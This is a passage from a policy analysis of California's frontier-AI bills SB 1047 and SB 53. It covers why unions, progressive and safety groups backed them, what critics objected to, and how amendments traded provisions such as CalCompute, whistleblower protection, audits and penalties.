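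| Economic Security California Action | Yes | – | Yes | – | Wider access to computing |
| SEIU | – | – | – | – | – |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | – | – | – | – | – |
| Latino Community Foundation | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2025 letter on SB 53 | Only in describing the bill | On young people | Yes | Yes | The advice of Newsom's own working group |

None of the supporters in the table argued from catastrophic risk alone. That gives some support to the "address both" reply, because groups found their own reasons to back a bill on catastrophic risk. It also means that the safety groups' partners might not support a bill that didn't address powerful companies.

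### How far letters show motive

The advocates were writing to persuade Governor Newsom, so the arguments they chose may differ from their own reasons for backing the bills. ParentsTogether Action addressed him as a fellow parent, and the entertainers reminded him that they had voted for him. Much of the 2025 letter matches SB 53's provisions to the recommendations of the working group he had convened.

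The sponsors also helped supporters with the wording. Their campaign page *Join the SB 1047 coalition* invited organizations to sign a ready-made letter and gave individuals a script for calling the governor's office. Another page, *Help spread the word!*, offered influencers talking points and draft video scripts. Both of the bill's witnesses in June 2024 warned about what "a handful" of companies were doing, as did ParentsTogether Action in September, and that group and McGinty both spoke of playing catch-up. These are common expressions, so the overlap proves little, but because the sponsors supplied so much wording, a shared phrase is weak evidence of a shared belief. The 2025 letter also seems to reuse older text, since the signatories wrote in one place that companies would report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and in another that they would report them to the Attorney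 General.

A signed letter is still a public commitment. NOW's leaders had to be willing to tell half a million members that they were lobbying on frontier AI, and to criticize a governor they had often praised. A letter is better evidence of motive when the group departs from the campaign's talking points or asks for something more after getting what directly benefits it. When a letter omits a reason, it is hard to tell whether the group held it, because the group may have thought another reason would work better.

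### SAG-AFTRA's argument from deepfakes to bioweapons

SAG-AFTRA had the longest distance to cover between its members' troubles and the bill. Its argument, as Lovely quotes and describes it, has four steps:

1. AI has already harmed the union's members through nonconsensual deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses.
2. The union therefore knows "all too well" the dangers that AI poses.
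3. Policymakers have a responsibility to protect the union's members and the public.
4. SB 1047 is "a measured first step" toward that protection.

Actors had seen their faces and voices copied, and the use of AI was a major point of dispute in their 118-day strike in 2023. They won a rule requiring studios to get a performer's informed consent and pay them before creating a digital replica.

Experiencing harm from AI teaches people about only some of its dangers. An actor who finds a fake video of herself learns how people misuse AI tools and how little stops them, but not whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Her experience does bear on whether companies will prevent foreseeable misuse without being forced to, a central question about SB 1047, which would have turned voluntary commitments into legal duties. To judge how likely a catastrophe was, the union needed other evidence,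 such as the warnings from AI company employees that the entertainers cited two weeks later.

Hardly anyone disputes that policymakers should protect the public. The bill's opponents denied that SB 1047 was a good way to do it.

The last step of the argument is sound for the public but weak for performers. SB 1047 would have given actors the same protection from bioweapons as everyone else, but it would have done almost nothing about deepfakes. Deepfakes of actors fall far short of the critical harms it named, and the image and voice generators behind most deepfakes take far less computing power to train than the models it covered. Performers also did not need the bill as a first step, because Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters while SB 1047 was still on his desk.

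The union could have made a better case by arguing from precedent. The draft that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in April 2024 counted dangerous abilities that a model would show only after outside experts had modified it, so a developer would have had to consider what other people might do with its product. That principle matters a great deal to performers, because whoever makes a deepfake usually didn't build the tool. SB 1047 would have established the principle only for catastrophes, and performers would have benefited only if legislators had later extended it to smaller harms.

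### Why an economic group co-sponsored the bills

Economic Security California Action had a more direct interest, since part of SB 1047 seems to have been its idea. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, credits the group with the idea of CalCompute, the public computing cluster. He writes that "apparently" someone struck a deal to combine the group's wish list with the safety provisions. His account relies on thin, anonymous sourcing, but it fits the group's own statements.

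The economic reasoning starts from the cost of computing. Training a leading model takes enormous clusters of specialized chips, which few companies own. Some of those companies, such as Google, also build their own models. A startup or university laboratory may therefore have to rent its most important input from a competitor that has a reason to charge it more than other customers or make it wait longer. To address this, the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 required transparent pricing for computing power, which Wiener told the committee would give startups "a shot" at getting it. The draft also planned CalCompute, a public alternative for startups, researchers and community groups.

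The group's director, Teri Olle, made a similar case after the veto in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). She blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed" industry and regretted the lost chance both to democratize access to AI and to protect Californians from harm. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) gave CalCompute as much prominence as the transparency rules and called it "a public option for cloud computing". A California Senate press release on SB 53's passage described CalCompute as industrial policy.

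At the June hearing, however, the group's witness, Ari Kagan, who had founded an AI startup, spent his two minutes warning of catastrophes such as AI wiping out California's electric grid or causing another pandemic. Of the bill's two witnesses, only Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice mentioned CalCompute, the public cluster. On its own, the hearing gives a misleading picture of the economic group's priorities.

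Kagan linked safety to competition in one respect, saying that under voluntary commitments a careful company falls behind its careless rivals, so a law that binds them all makes competition fairer. The two aims can also conflict, because compliance costs burden small companies more. SB 1047 reduced that problem by covering only the most expensive models.

### Whether the actors cared about catastrophic risk

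Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, thought the actors' support had little to do with the bill's purpose. The day after the veto, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that Encode Justice had recruited more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA. Without naming any of them, he said that they knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they liked anything that "hurts AI".

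At least two actors gave mixed reasons for concern about AI. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* quotes a video in which the comedian Adam Conover called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing". In the same sentence, he said the industry's billionaires were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them. Conover rejected one kind of catastrophe, but the bill also covered weapons and cyberattacks carried out by people. He didn't say which risks he meant, and he mainly criticized the people in charge. The Daily Dot reported that Mark Ruffalo warned on Instagram of terrorist attacks, lost jobs and deepfakes.

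Other signatories do not fit Ball's description. According to Alexander, Joseph Gordon-Levitt is a longtime effective altruist, part of a movement that has funded and staffed much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Gordon-Levitt's statement favored moving "as fast as we can" while taking care not to break anything. Jason George, a member of the union's board, compared Geoffrey Hinton to the physicist in the film *Oppenheimer* and said he was not afraid of AI but wanted guardrails on it. Sean Astin, another board member, wrote to Newsom that SB 1047 was the only bill aimed at the largest language models and computing clusters. These men could still dislike AI, since public campaigners have good reason to sound moderate, but they clearly knew what the bill was for.

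Alexander conceded part of the charge in his reply to Ball. He thought SAG-AFTRA's official letter read as if the union would support almost any law against AI, while the entertainers' later letter showed a more specific interest in existential risk. He was probably too hard on the union, whose letter described the bill's safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks. His distinction is still useful because of the letters' timing. The entertainers wrote a week after Newsom had signed the replica bills, by which point performers who cared only about their own likenesses could have stopped. An anonymous, sympathetic source in touch with them told The Verge that one of the signatories had written the letter, that many had read the whole bill, and that some called it "the big one". Given the source, this is only modest evidence. It is compatible with Ball's claim that Encode Justice recruited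 the entertainers, since they could have come to understand the cause after being recruited to it.

General dislike of AI is harder to rule out as SAG-AFTRA's motive than self-interest, but it fits poorly with how selective the union was. SAG-AFTRA was tracking 18 other AI bills in 2024, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright, and The Verge reports that SB 1047 was the first bill it had backed outside its own industry. California's legislature passed more than 40 AI bills that year, including some on subjects far from acting, such as self-driving trucks. A union that wanted to hurt AI in general would have had many earlier chances to do so.

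Ball was therefore right that some actors cared about things other than catastrophe, but wrong to describe the whole group that way. Most of the 125 or more signatories said nothing on record about AI risk beyond signing the letter, so it is unclear whether his description fits them.

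## Why ethics researchers, digital-rights groups and some progressives objected or stayed out

SB 1047's critics outside the large AI companies made four objections. They said the bill dealt with speculative harms while neglecting present ones, would burden open models and universities, threatened speech or civil liberties, and was too weak or had the wrong target. Most critics made more than one of these objections, so it is not obvious which mattered most.

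### Speculative harms and present ones

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, contrasted hypothetical risks with demonstrable ones in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She accepted that AI needed governing but thought the evidence for SB 1047 was poor. She cited a paper on openly released models by the researcher Sayash Kapoor and colleagues to argue that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. She added that nobody had yet developed the standard tests a company would need to tell whether its model could cause a critical harm.

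The day before, Fei-Fei Li had written in an op-ed, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), that the most alarming thing about the bill was its failure to address harms such as "bias and deepfakes". Russell Wald, executive director of the Stanford institute that Li co-directs, asked whether the state should "put laws on companies for something that's speculative", according to The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* (2024). Academic researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement of opposition. CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, quotes them as calling the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical".

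The digital-rights group EFF made the distraction argument most plainly, writing in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee that focusing on long-term catastrophes "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us" (EFF, 2024).

Wiener answered the charge of neglect by pointing to the legislature's other AI bills, saying that "you can't do everything in one bill" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). On the charge of speculation, he and two of the sponsors' leaders said they were far more concerned with catastrophes than with human extinction (Lovely, 2024, *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). Their answer corrects Lofgren's description of the risks as "existential", but an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack was still hypothetical in 2024.

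A better reply is that nobody can demonstrate an unprecedented disaster before it happens, so requiring legislators to wait for demonstrated harm would stop them from acting on any danger of this kind. They have to rely on expert judgment, and Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues had told state leaders that the risks could emerge within years. Lofgren's complaint about immature tests is harder to answer, because it concerns whether a company could comply even if the danger was real. But she overstated the duty when she wrote that firms would have to adhere to guidance that did not yet exist. The amendments that California Assembly committee staff set out in June required developers only to "consider" such guidance.

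The positions of the best-known critics of AI's present harms are less clear. The AI Now Institute, Data & Society and DAIR, the institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, all study those harms, but none is on the April or June 2024 register, so their positions aren't recorded there. The critics' general writings don't establish their positions on the bill either. EFF quoted at length from an essay by Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, and Lofgren cited Kapoor's paper, but both works were about AI in general, and EFF and Lofgren applied them to SB 1047 themselves.

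### Open models and universities

Critics feared that SB 1047 would lead companies to stop publishing the weights of their models, which let anyone download, run and change a model. The bill threatened developers with liability when other people misused their models. It also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but they cannot take back a model once its weights are public.

Lofgren argued that this would also affect firms the bill didn't cover. Small companies could use advanced models, she wrote, only because bigger companies had made them available, and nobody would build a product on a model its developer could switch off. She also cited a July 2024 federal report that recommended monitoring open models without restricting them for the time being. Li wrote that the "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community" and deprive computer science students of the models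 they learn from.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which promote or publish open AI, told Wiener that researchers, regulators and civil society can test open models more easily, and called this transparency crucial to protecting civil and human rights. A law that discourages open release could make present harms harder to find for groups that audit models for bias. The three organizations also compared the bill's demands to asking the maker of a word processor for assurance that nobody would type a ransom note on it.

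Li's claim about the kill switch was defensible when she made it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) accuses the bill's opponents of several false claims but treats this one as ambiguous. Amendments in June had limited the shutdown duty to copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer", but another line of the bill still applied it to any covered model. The final amendments in August added the limit there too. The version Newsom vetoed did not require developers to be able to shut down models that other people had downloaded.

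Supporters also replied that universities and small firms fell far below the bill's thresholds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had quoted figures showing that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 of the specialized chips used for AI, while Meta was aiming for 350,000. Li conceded that academic models were below the threshold but argued that they would cross it if public investment grew as she hoped. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman that public bodies, philanthropies and coalitions of researchers sometimes train large models too.

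Even with its thresholds, the bill could have indirectly affected people it didn't regulate. A student with no duties under it would still lose something if Meta stopped publishing its models. Brookings accepts that SB 1047 would have made open release harder in some cases, because a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care. People could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Openness therefore conflicted with preventing catastrophe, and better drafting would not have removed that conflict. It is uncertain how much liability the bill would have added, because existing negligence law may already expose developers to similar claims.

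Mozilla still objected to the bill after the August amendments. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), it asked Newsom to pursue alternatives that addressed "concrete AI risks". Its remaining example was a new state board that would oversee the computing thresholds with no duty to update them as AI proved safe. That could have become a nuisance over time, but few startups or universities were likely to reach the bill's separate $100 million cost threshold, which regulators could not lower under the June draft.

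Wald worried that rules like SB 1047's would stop students from doing safety research. He favored mandatory incident reporting, modeled on aviation. SB 1047 required developers to report safety incidents, but his version would also have helped consumers tell companies about their concerns.

### Speech, privacy and EFF's letter

EFF sent its letter on 26 March 2024, a week before the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing. The committee's analysis doesn't list EFF, which first appears on the Assembly's June register, so EFF took an interest earlier than the register suggests.

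Organizations with the same formal position could want very different changes to the bill. EFF registered as "support if amended", but in the letter it asked the legislature to amend the bill "to focus on the creation of CalCompute", which would have removed nearly all of the safety provisions. Anthropic took the same position but asked for changes that left safety plans and liability in place. EFF agreed that developers should assess the risks of their systems as standard practice, but it thought the bill's terms were so vague that only the richest corporations could comply.

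| EFF's request or complaint in March 2024 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Keep CalCompute, with full public funding and independence from large companies | CalCompute stayed, but without guaranteed funding |
| Give affected groups continuing input, to guard against industry capture | The June draft created a board with open-source, academic and industry members |
| The bill did not define a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" | The June draft tied incidents to a demonstrably higher risk of critical harm |
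| The list of harms ended with an open-ended category of comparable threats | A similar category stayed in the June draft |
| Developers faced criminal penalties if a safety determination proved wrong | The June draft dropped these determinations, and civil liability replaced the penalty of perjury in August |
| Computing companies had to keep customer records for seven years and give them to officials on request | The rule stayed in the June draft |
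| Computing companies had to be able to shut a model down | The rule stayed in the June draft |

EFF's civil-liberties argument was about the last two rows. It warned that vague powers to demand records or a shutdown opened the door to "troublesome government control" over models that people were using lawfully. The drafts partly limited that danger. The record-keeping rule applied only to customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, not to ordinary users of cloud services. In the April draft, the Attorney General could seek a court-ordered shutdown only after harm or when public safety was under imminent threat.

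Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objected on free-speech grounds. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* called the bill "questionably constitutional" and relied on Supreme Court decisions about electronic communications. It also warned that developers could go to prison because they would have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years. Brookings replies that a person commits perjury in California only by willfully stating something they know to be false, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have counted.

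EFF and the Chamber of Progress both used phishing to show how hard it is to build a "safe" model. Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay EFF quoted, argue that a phishing email is just an ordinary email and that the malicious part is the attachment or linked web page. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. This is a good argument against expecting a model to judge its users' intentions, but an ordinary phishing email falls far short of SB 1047's critical harms. A request for help with a dangerous pathogen would have been a closer test, and in that case the model's answer can itself be dangerous.

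EFF's position was the same in the June 2024 register, and there is no sign that it changed later. The August amendments addressed some of its complaints, but the legislature never reduced the bill to CalCompute, which was EFF's condition for supporting it. EFF doesn't appear to have taken a public position on SB 53.

### Too weak, or aimed at the wrong target

Some critics wanted a tougher bill. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure of AI training data. In *California SB 1047* (Eleveld and Jaisimha, 2024), they admired Wiener's first draft for creating a duty of care, even though it left out training data. By 23 August they thought the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They objected most to the Attorney General losing the power to sue over negligent safety practices before anything went wrong. They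 compared this to holding an oil company accountable for negligent drilling only after a spill. Brookings agrees that the change greatly weakened the bill, but notes that the state could still sue when a critical harm was imminent.

Eleveld and Jaisimha made their own version of the distraction argument. They feared that legislators would ignore AI in later sessions, thinking SB 1047 "took care of all that". On this view, a weak catastrophic-risk law could keep other AI laws from passing even if nobody opposed them. SB 1047 was vetoed, so this prediction was never tested.

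Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* joked that SB 1047 was meant to stop *Terminator 2* from coming true. But it also reported that the same round of committee decisions weakened both SB 1047 and AB 2930, a bill on discriminatory algorithms. Advocates on both issues were losing provisions, which fits the "address both" reply better than the idea that one cause was gaining at the other's expense.

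Critics of SB 53 have made similar complaints about its whistleblower rules. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* lists flaws that include the narrow definition of a covered employee and the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* is more favorable, calling the protections a "partial success" because employees can now report more kinds of safety problem to the authorities. The narrow scope matters particularly to ethics researchers. Local News Matters notes that Google employees spoke out in 2021 after the company fired the co-leads of its Ethical AI team. SB 53 would probably not protect someone in a similar job who reported that a model discriminated.

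Wald and Li thought SB 1047 had the wrong target. Wald believed rules should govern AI's effects rather than the technology itself. Li called the threshold for computing power and cost arbitrary. Their position resembles Newsom's in his veto message. Regulating effects works poorly for the theft of a model's weights, which can happen before the developer has released anything.

### The interests each side alleged

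Lovely, who sympathized with the bill, reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and one of the bill's fiercest opponents, had recently backed Li's startup, and that her op-ed did not mention the investment. He also reported that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team.

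Opponents made similar charges against the sponsors. According to Goldman, Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism as "EA just doing EA things". She noted that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to that movement, and that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Elon Musk's AI company. Hendrycks had told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

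These ties are a reason to check the critics' claims. Li was right that the shutdown rule could be read to cover open models, but wrong to suggest that "budding coders" would have to predict every use of their models, since the bill did not cover those coders. Lofgren represented much of Silicon Valley and would have had reason to worry about its economy even without donations. For some critics, research and business are hard to separate. Ion Stoica, who predicted that SB 1047 would let foreign open models overtake American ones, is both a Berkeley professor and a co-founder of the AI company Databricks.

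Industry also borrowed the distraction argument. CalChamber, which represents employers, repeated Lofgren's list of neglected harms, including discrimination and lost jobs, in its campaign against SB 1047. It has also put five AI bills on a list of costly legislation because they would "overregulate" the AI tools that businesses use. The Chamber probably cited present harms more to oppose SB 1047 than to seek laws addressing them.

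### What the critics had in common

The table shows which objections each critic made and what each liked in the bill or wanted from a law.

| Critic | Speculative or neglected harms | Open models, research or small developers | Civil liberties | Too weak or wrong target | Liked or wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | CalCompute |
| Lofgren | Yes | Yes | – | – | CalCompute; whistleblower protection |
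| Li | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | More public investment in AI |
| Wald | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Mandatory incident reporting |
| University researchers | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Mozilla only, later | Yes | Users' privacy | – | CalCompute |
| Eleveld and Jaisimha | – | – | – | Yes | A duty of care; training-data disclosure |

Everyone in the table who objected that SB 1047 neglected present harms also worried about open models, research or small developers. Few of these critics work mainly on present harms. The founders of the Transparency Coalition come closest, and they wanted a stronger bill.

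SB 53 gives a rough test of which objection mattered more. It does no more about bias, deepfakes or lost jobs than SB 1047 did, but it has no shutdown rule and does not forbid the release of any model. If neglect of present harms had been the main problem, SB 53 should have drawn as much criticism. Instead, Oakland Privacy dropped its conditions, and the Transparency Coalition registered support even though its founders had called SB 1047, the stronger bill, a lapdog. In a letter on SB 53's costs, Encode (2025) named the report that Li co-led as the bill's foundation but acknowledged that the report endorsed no legislation. The test is imperfect because a milder bill gives all critics less to object to.

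EFF can't simply be grouped with advocates who prefer laws on present harms to laws on catastrophic ones either. It was among the opponents of a bill on automated decisions that legislators later narrowed to choices such as hiring and firing, according to Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024), though it may have thought the bill too weak.

People therefore divided over SB 1047 more by their views on openness and state power than by whether they focused on present or future harms. Academic work and industry ties also predicted their positions less well. Bengio and Hinton were as eminent in research as Li, but they supported the bill, as did Musk, who owned an AI company. Safety groups and advocates of openness still disagree about whether a company should be free to publish a model that might be dangerous. SB 53 avoided that question by leaving the decision to the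 developer.

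## What each partner gained and lost in the amendments

Between SB 1047's first drafts and SB 53's signing, the safety groups lost more of their provisions than the unions and progressive groups did. But most of SB 53's requirements for companies began as safety provisions. CalCompute, the progressive partners' main gain, has no effect until the legislature funds it.

The table follows the main provisions through six versions. The June 2024 and July 2025 columns include the changes the Assembly's privacy committee was making at the time. Where no request is on record, the second column names whoever had the most to gain.

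| Provision | Partner | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | Economic Security California Action | State to create it | State to create it | Consortium to plan it, if funded | Same | Same | Same |
| Consortium seats | Labor; public-interest groups | – | – | Eligible, no set number | Same | Three each, of 14 | Three each, of 14 |
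| Fair pricing | Economic Security California Action | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Whistleblower protection | Shared | Employees | Employees | Contractors too | Contractors too | Contractors too | Employees working on catastrophic risk |
| Duties before release | Safety groups | No release at unreasonable risk | Same | Same | – | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| Shutdown capability | Safety groups | Required | Required | Required for models the developer controls | – | Disclose whether it exists | – |
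| Oversight body | Safety groups | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board | – | Attorney General may redefine who is covered | Department of Technology advises on who is covered |
| Independent audits | Safety groups | Optional | From 2028 | From 2026 | – | From 2030 | – |
| Damages for harm | Safety groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Maximum penalty | Safety groups | 10% of development cost, then 30% | Same | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | – | $10 million | $1 million |

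### CalCompute and the labor seats

In spring 2024, SB 1047 would have required the state's Department of Technology to create CalCompute with the help of consultants. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) lists the required consultants as national laboratories, public universities, and relevant professional associations or private companies, with no mention of unions. The arrangement was the same in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), although Wiener had by then agreed to move CalCompute into the state's university system.

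Labor was added to the text between then and the bill's passage in late August. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), replaced the consultants with a 14-member consortium. Unions representing affected workers were eligible for it, along with ethicists and consumer advocates, but the bill did not set a number of seats for any of these groups. The March 2025 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) used the same wording.

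By 8 July 2025, the draft reserved three seats for labor, to be filled by the Speaker of the Assembly, and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest advocates, to be filled by the Senate Rules Committee. No public record seems to show who asked for these seats. Two unions were registered supporters by mid-July, so the labor seats may have been meant to reward their support or to secure it, but the timing alone can't show which.

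The seats give labor a say in the consortium's report, which must estimate what CalCompute would cost, recommend who should run it and who may use it, and describe how it could give priority to the existing public-sector workforce. That last item matters to SEIU's public-sector members. Labor and the public-interest members together have six of the 14 votes, so they would need two more for a majority. Under the July draft, members were unpaid and the consortium dissolved once it submitted its report. Neither the seats nor the report gives unions any say over how companies build AI or how employers use it.

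CalCompute also shrank from a cluster that the state had to create to a framework for creating one. The Future of Life Institute did not get the limits on private donations it requested in 2024. SB 53 lets the University of California accept private money for the cluster if the university hosts it.

The consortium's framework is due by 1 January 2027, but the law sets up the consortium only "upon appropriation". It is unclear whether the legislature had provided the money by late 2026, or whether anyone had filled the 14 seats. Without an appropriation, labor's clearest gain from the two bills has no practical effect.

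### The pricing rules

Economic Security California Action's clearest loss was SB 1047's pricing section, which the August 2024 amendments removed. The section would have required developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish a uniform price schedule for a given quality and quantity of service. It would also have barred unlawful discrimination and anticompetitive conduct in setting prices or granting access. Cluster operators could still have offered free or cheaper computing to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

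On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) asked the Assembly Appropriations Committee to delete the section, writing that it was unrelated to catastrophic risk and might have "unintended consequences for market dynamics". The section was deleted three weeks later. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, attributes the deletion to feedback from startups and larger companies, also about unintended consequences. The shared phrase suggests Anthropic was one of those companies, though others may have asked for the deletion too.

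The rules were supposed to benefit startups, so the startups' complaints count against the rules. The exception for free or discounted computing may have been a problem because it did not cover commercial startups, some of which rely on free credits from cloud companies. Wiener dropped the whole section rather than widen the exception, and it did not return in SB 53.

Economic Security California Action does not appear to have objected in public to the loss of the pricing rules. It stayed with SB 1047 until the veto and then sponsored SB 53. This suggests that it valued the rest of the package, or at least CalCompute, enough to accept the loss. Still, a safety group was left to explain to the public why its partner's provision had been removed.

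### Whistleblower protection

Unions and safety groups both had reasons to want whistleblower protection. It expanded during 2024 and shrank in 2025. The spring draft covered employees who reported violations to the Attorney General. By July it also referred to contractors and subcontractors, and Anthropic complained that this could cover "anything from data labelers to food vendors". Wiener kept contractors in the bill but let them use the developer's internal reporting process instead of building their own. The version that passed also covered unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. An employee could report a dangerous model even if the company had broken no law.

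The March 2025 draft of SB 53 also let workers who won retaliation cases recover attorney's fees. Once a worker showed that reporting a danger had contributed to the punishment, the draft required the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections still covered contractors in July 2025 but not in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its September analysis that this left out auditors and red-teamers, the people companies hire to attack a model and find its weaknesses. The bill requires large developers to disclose how far they use outside evaluators, but it does not protect an evaluator who finds that a company is hiding a danger.

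SB 53 still adds to existing law by protecting some employees who report serious risks that don't involve illegal conduct. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that existing law was enough, since it already protects people who report illegal conduct. But Newsom's working group had pointed out that a company can create a serious risk without doing anything illegal, for instance by ignoring its own safety policy.

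### The safety groups' provisions

SB 1047's spring draft required a developer to decide, before training, whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities in the finished model. If it could not, it had to put safeguards in place before training began. Trade associations called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee removed this step in June, but the change made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model now had to assess the model's risks and could no longer avoid this by declaring the model safe in advance.

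The August amendments gave industry more. Calvin lists the main ones:

- The duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm became a duty of reasonable care, a standard familiar from existing negligence law.
- The Attorney General could seek civil penalties from developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.
- The Frontier Model Division, a new regulator, disappeared. An existing state agency took over its three most important tasks: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors.
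- The board overseeing that work grew from five members to nine, with seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

The safety groups gained ground on audits that year. In April, the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory audits by independent firms or the new regulator, arguing that large companies should not be "grading their own homework". In June, the Assembly committee agreed to require audits from 2028, and an auditor's certificate before any release. The final bill moved the start of audits up to 2026 but no longer required a certificate before release.

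These concessions won over few opponents, with Anthropic the most notable exception. In early September, CalChamber (2024) listed SB 1047 among the bills it would ask Newsom to veto. A letter of 19 August published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

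After the veto, Wiener started again with a bill that left out almost all of the safety groups' provisions. The March 2025 draft of SB 53 had only two substantive parts, CalCompute and whistleblower protection, and was close to the CalCompute bill that EFF had wanted a year earlier.

The safety provisions came back in July, after the working group had reported, but as duties to disclose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes a draft that let a company release a model posing a catastrophic risk if it published its reasons. The committee added a duty to disclose whether the company could shut down its model, but did not require the company to keep that ability. It also restored annual audits, but delayed them until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Neither the shutdown disclosure nor the audits lasted until September.

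### The last weeks of SB 53

Most of the final cuts came in Wiener's amendments of 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly's vote. The amendments removed the audits and the protection for contractors, cut the maximum penalty, and barred local governments from regulating frontier models. The revenue threshold for the bill's heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million a year. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they used internally, and could send confidential summaries to the state instead. They now had to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone was hurt.

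Committee staff wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" but did not say who had asked for which changes. The trade associations' letters explain some of them. The California Chamber of Commerce and its partners had objected to the protection for contractors in July, and in September they called even a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. But they had also opposed basing the law on a company's revenue, arguing that small companies can build risky models too and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The amendments went against that argument by raising the revenue threshold fivefold, so the letters don't explain the whole package. Wiener also needed Newsom's signature, and the staff analysis does not show whether the governor's office asked for anything.

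One change went the other way. In July, a catastrophic risk had to threaten more than 100 people with death or serious injury, but by September the threshold was more than 50. However, the September version required the harm to come from a single incident, while the July draft had also counted a "scheme, or course of conduct".

Losing the audits probably hurt the safety groups most. Without an auditor, the state has to rely largely on a company's own reports, or on a whistleblower, to learn whether the company follows its safety framework. Staff noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, so removing them moved the bill further from the report it was meant to implement.

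SB 53's smaller penalty also matters, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. SB 1047 would have capped the fine for a first violation at a tenth of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a newly trained model, that cost had to exceed $100 million, so the cap would have been at least $10 million. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the state can fine a company for failing to publish or report even if no one is in danger yet.

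Labor and civil-rights groups lost less in these weeks, though they did lose the protection for contractors. The ban on local rules covers frontier models, so cities should still be free to regulate hiring software or police cameras.

No partner appears to have protested publicly or left. All three sponsors were still listed on 11 September, and Economic Security California Action's national network welcomed the law when Newsom signed it. The Future of Life Institute's position is less clear. It joined the register after the July hearing, when the bill again included the audits it had asked for in 2024, so it may have signed up for a stronger bill than the one that passed. The sponsors had seen a stronger bill vetoed the year before and may well have preferred a weak law to a second veto.

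### Anthropic's move from criticism to support

Anthropic's position changed twice. In July 2024 the company said it did not support SB 1047 as written and would commit to supporting it only if Wiener made all the changes it proposed. On 21 August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). By September 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53 outright.

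The table compares the company's main requests of July 2024 with the two final texts.

| Anthropic's request | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but another agency took some of its powers | No such body |
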